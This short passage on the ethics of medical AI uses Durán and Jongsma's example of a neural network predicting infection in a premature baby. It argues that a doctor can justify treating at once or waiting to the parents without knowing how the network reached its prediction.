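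Some decisions need reasons unrelated to how the network works. In an example from Durán and Jongsma, a network predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both can accept that the prediction is reliable. The parents are entitled to hear why their doctor chose one course over the other, and the doctor can tell them without knowing how the network made its prediction.
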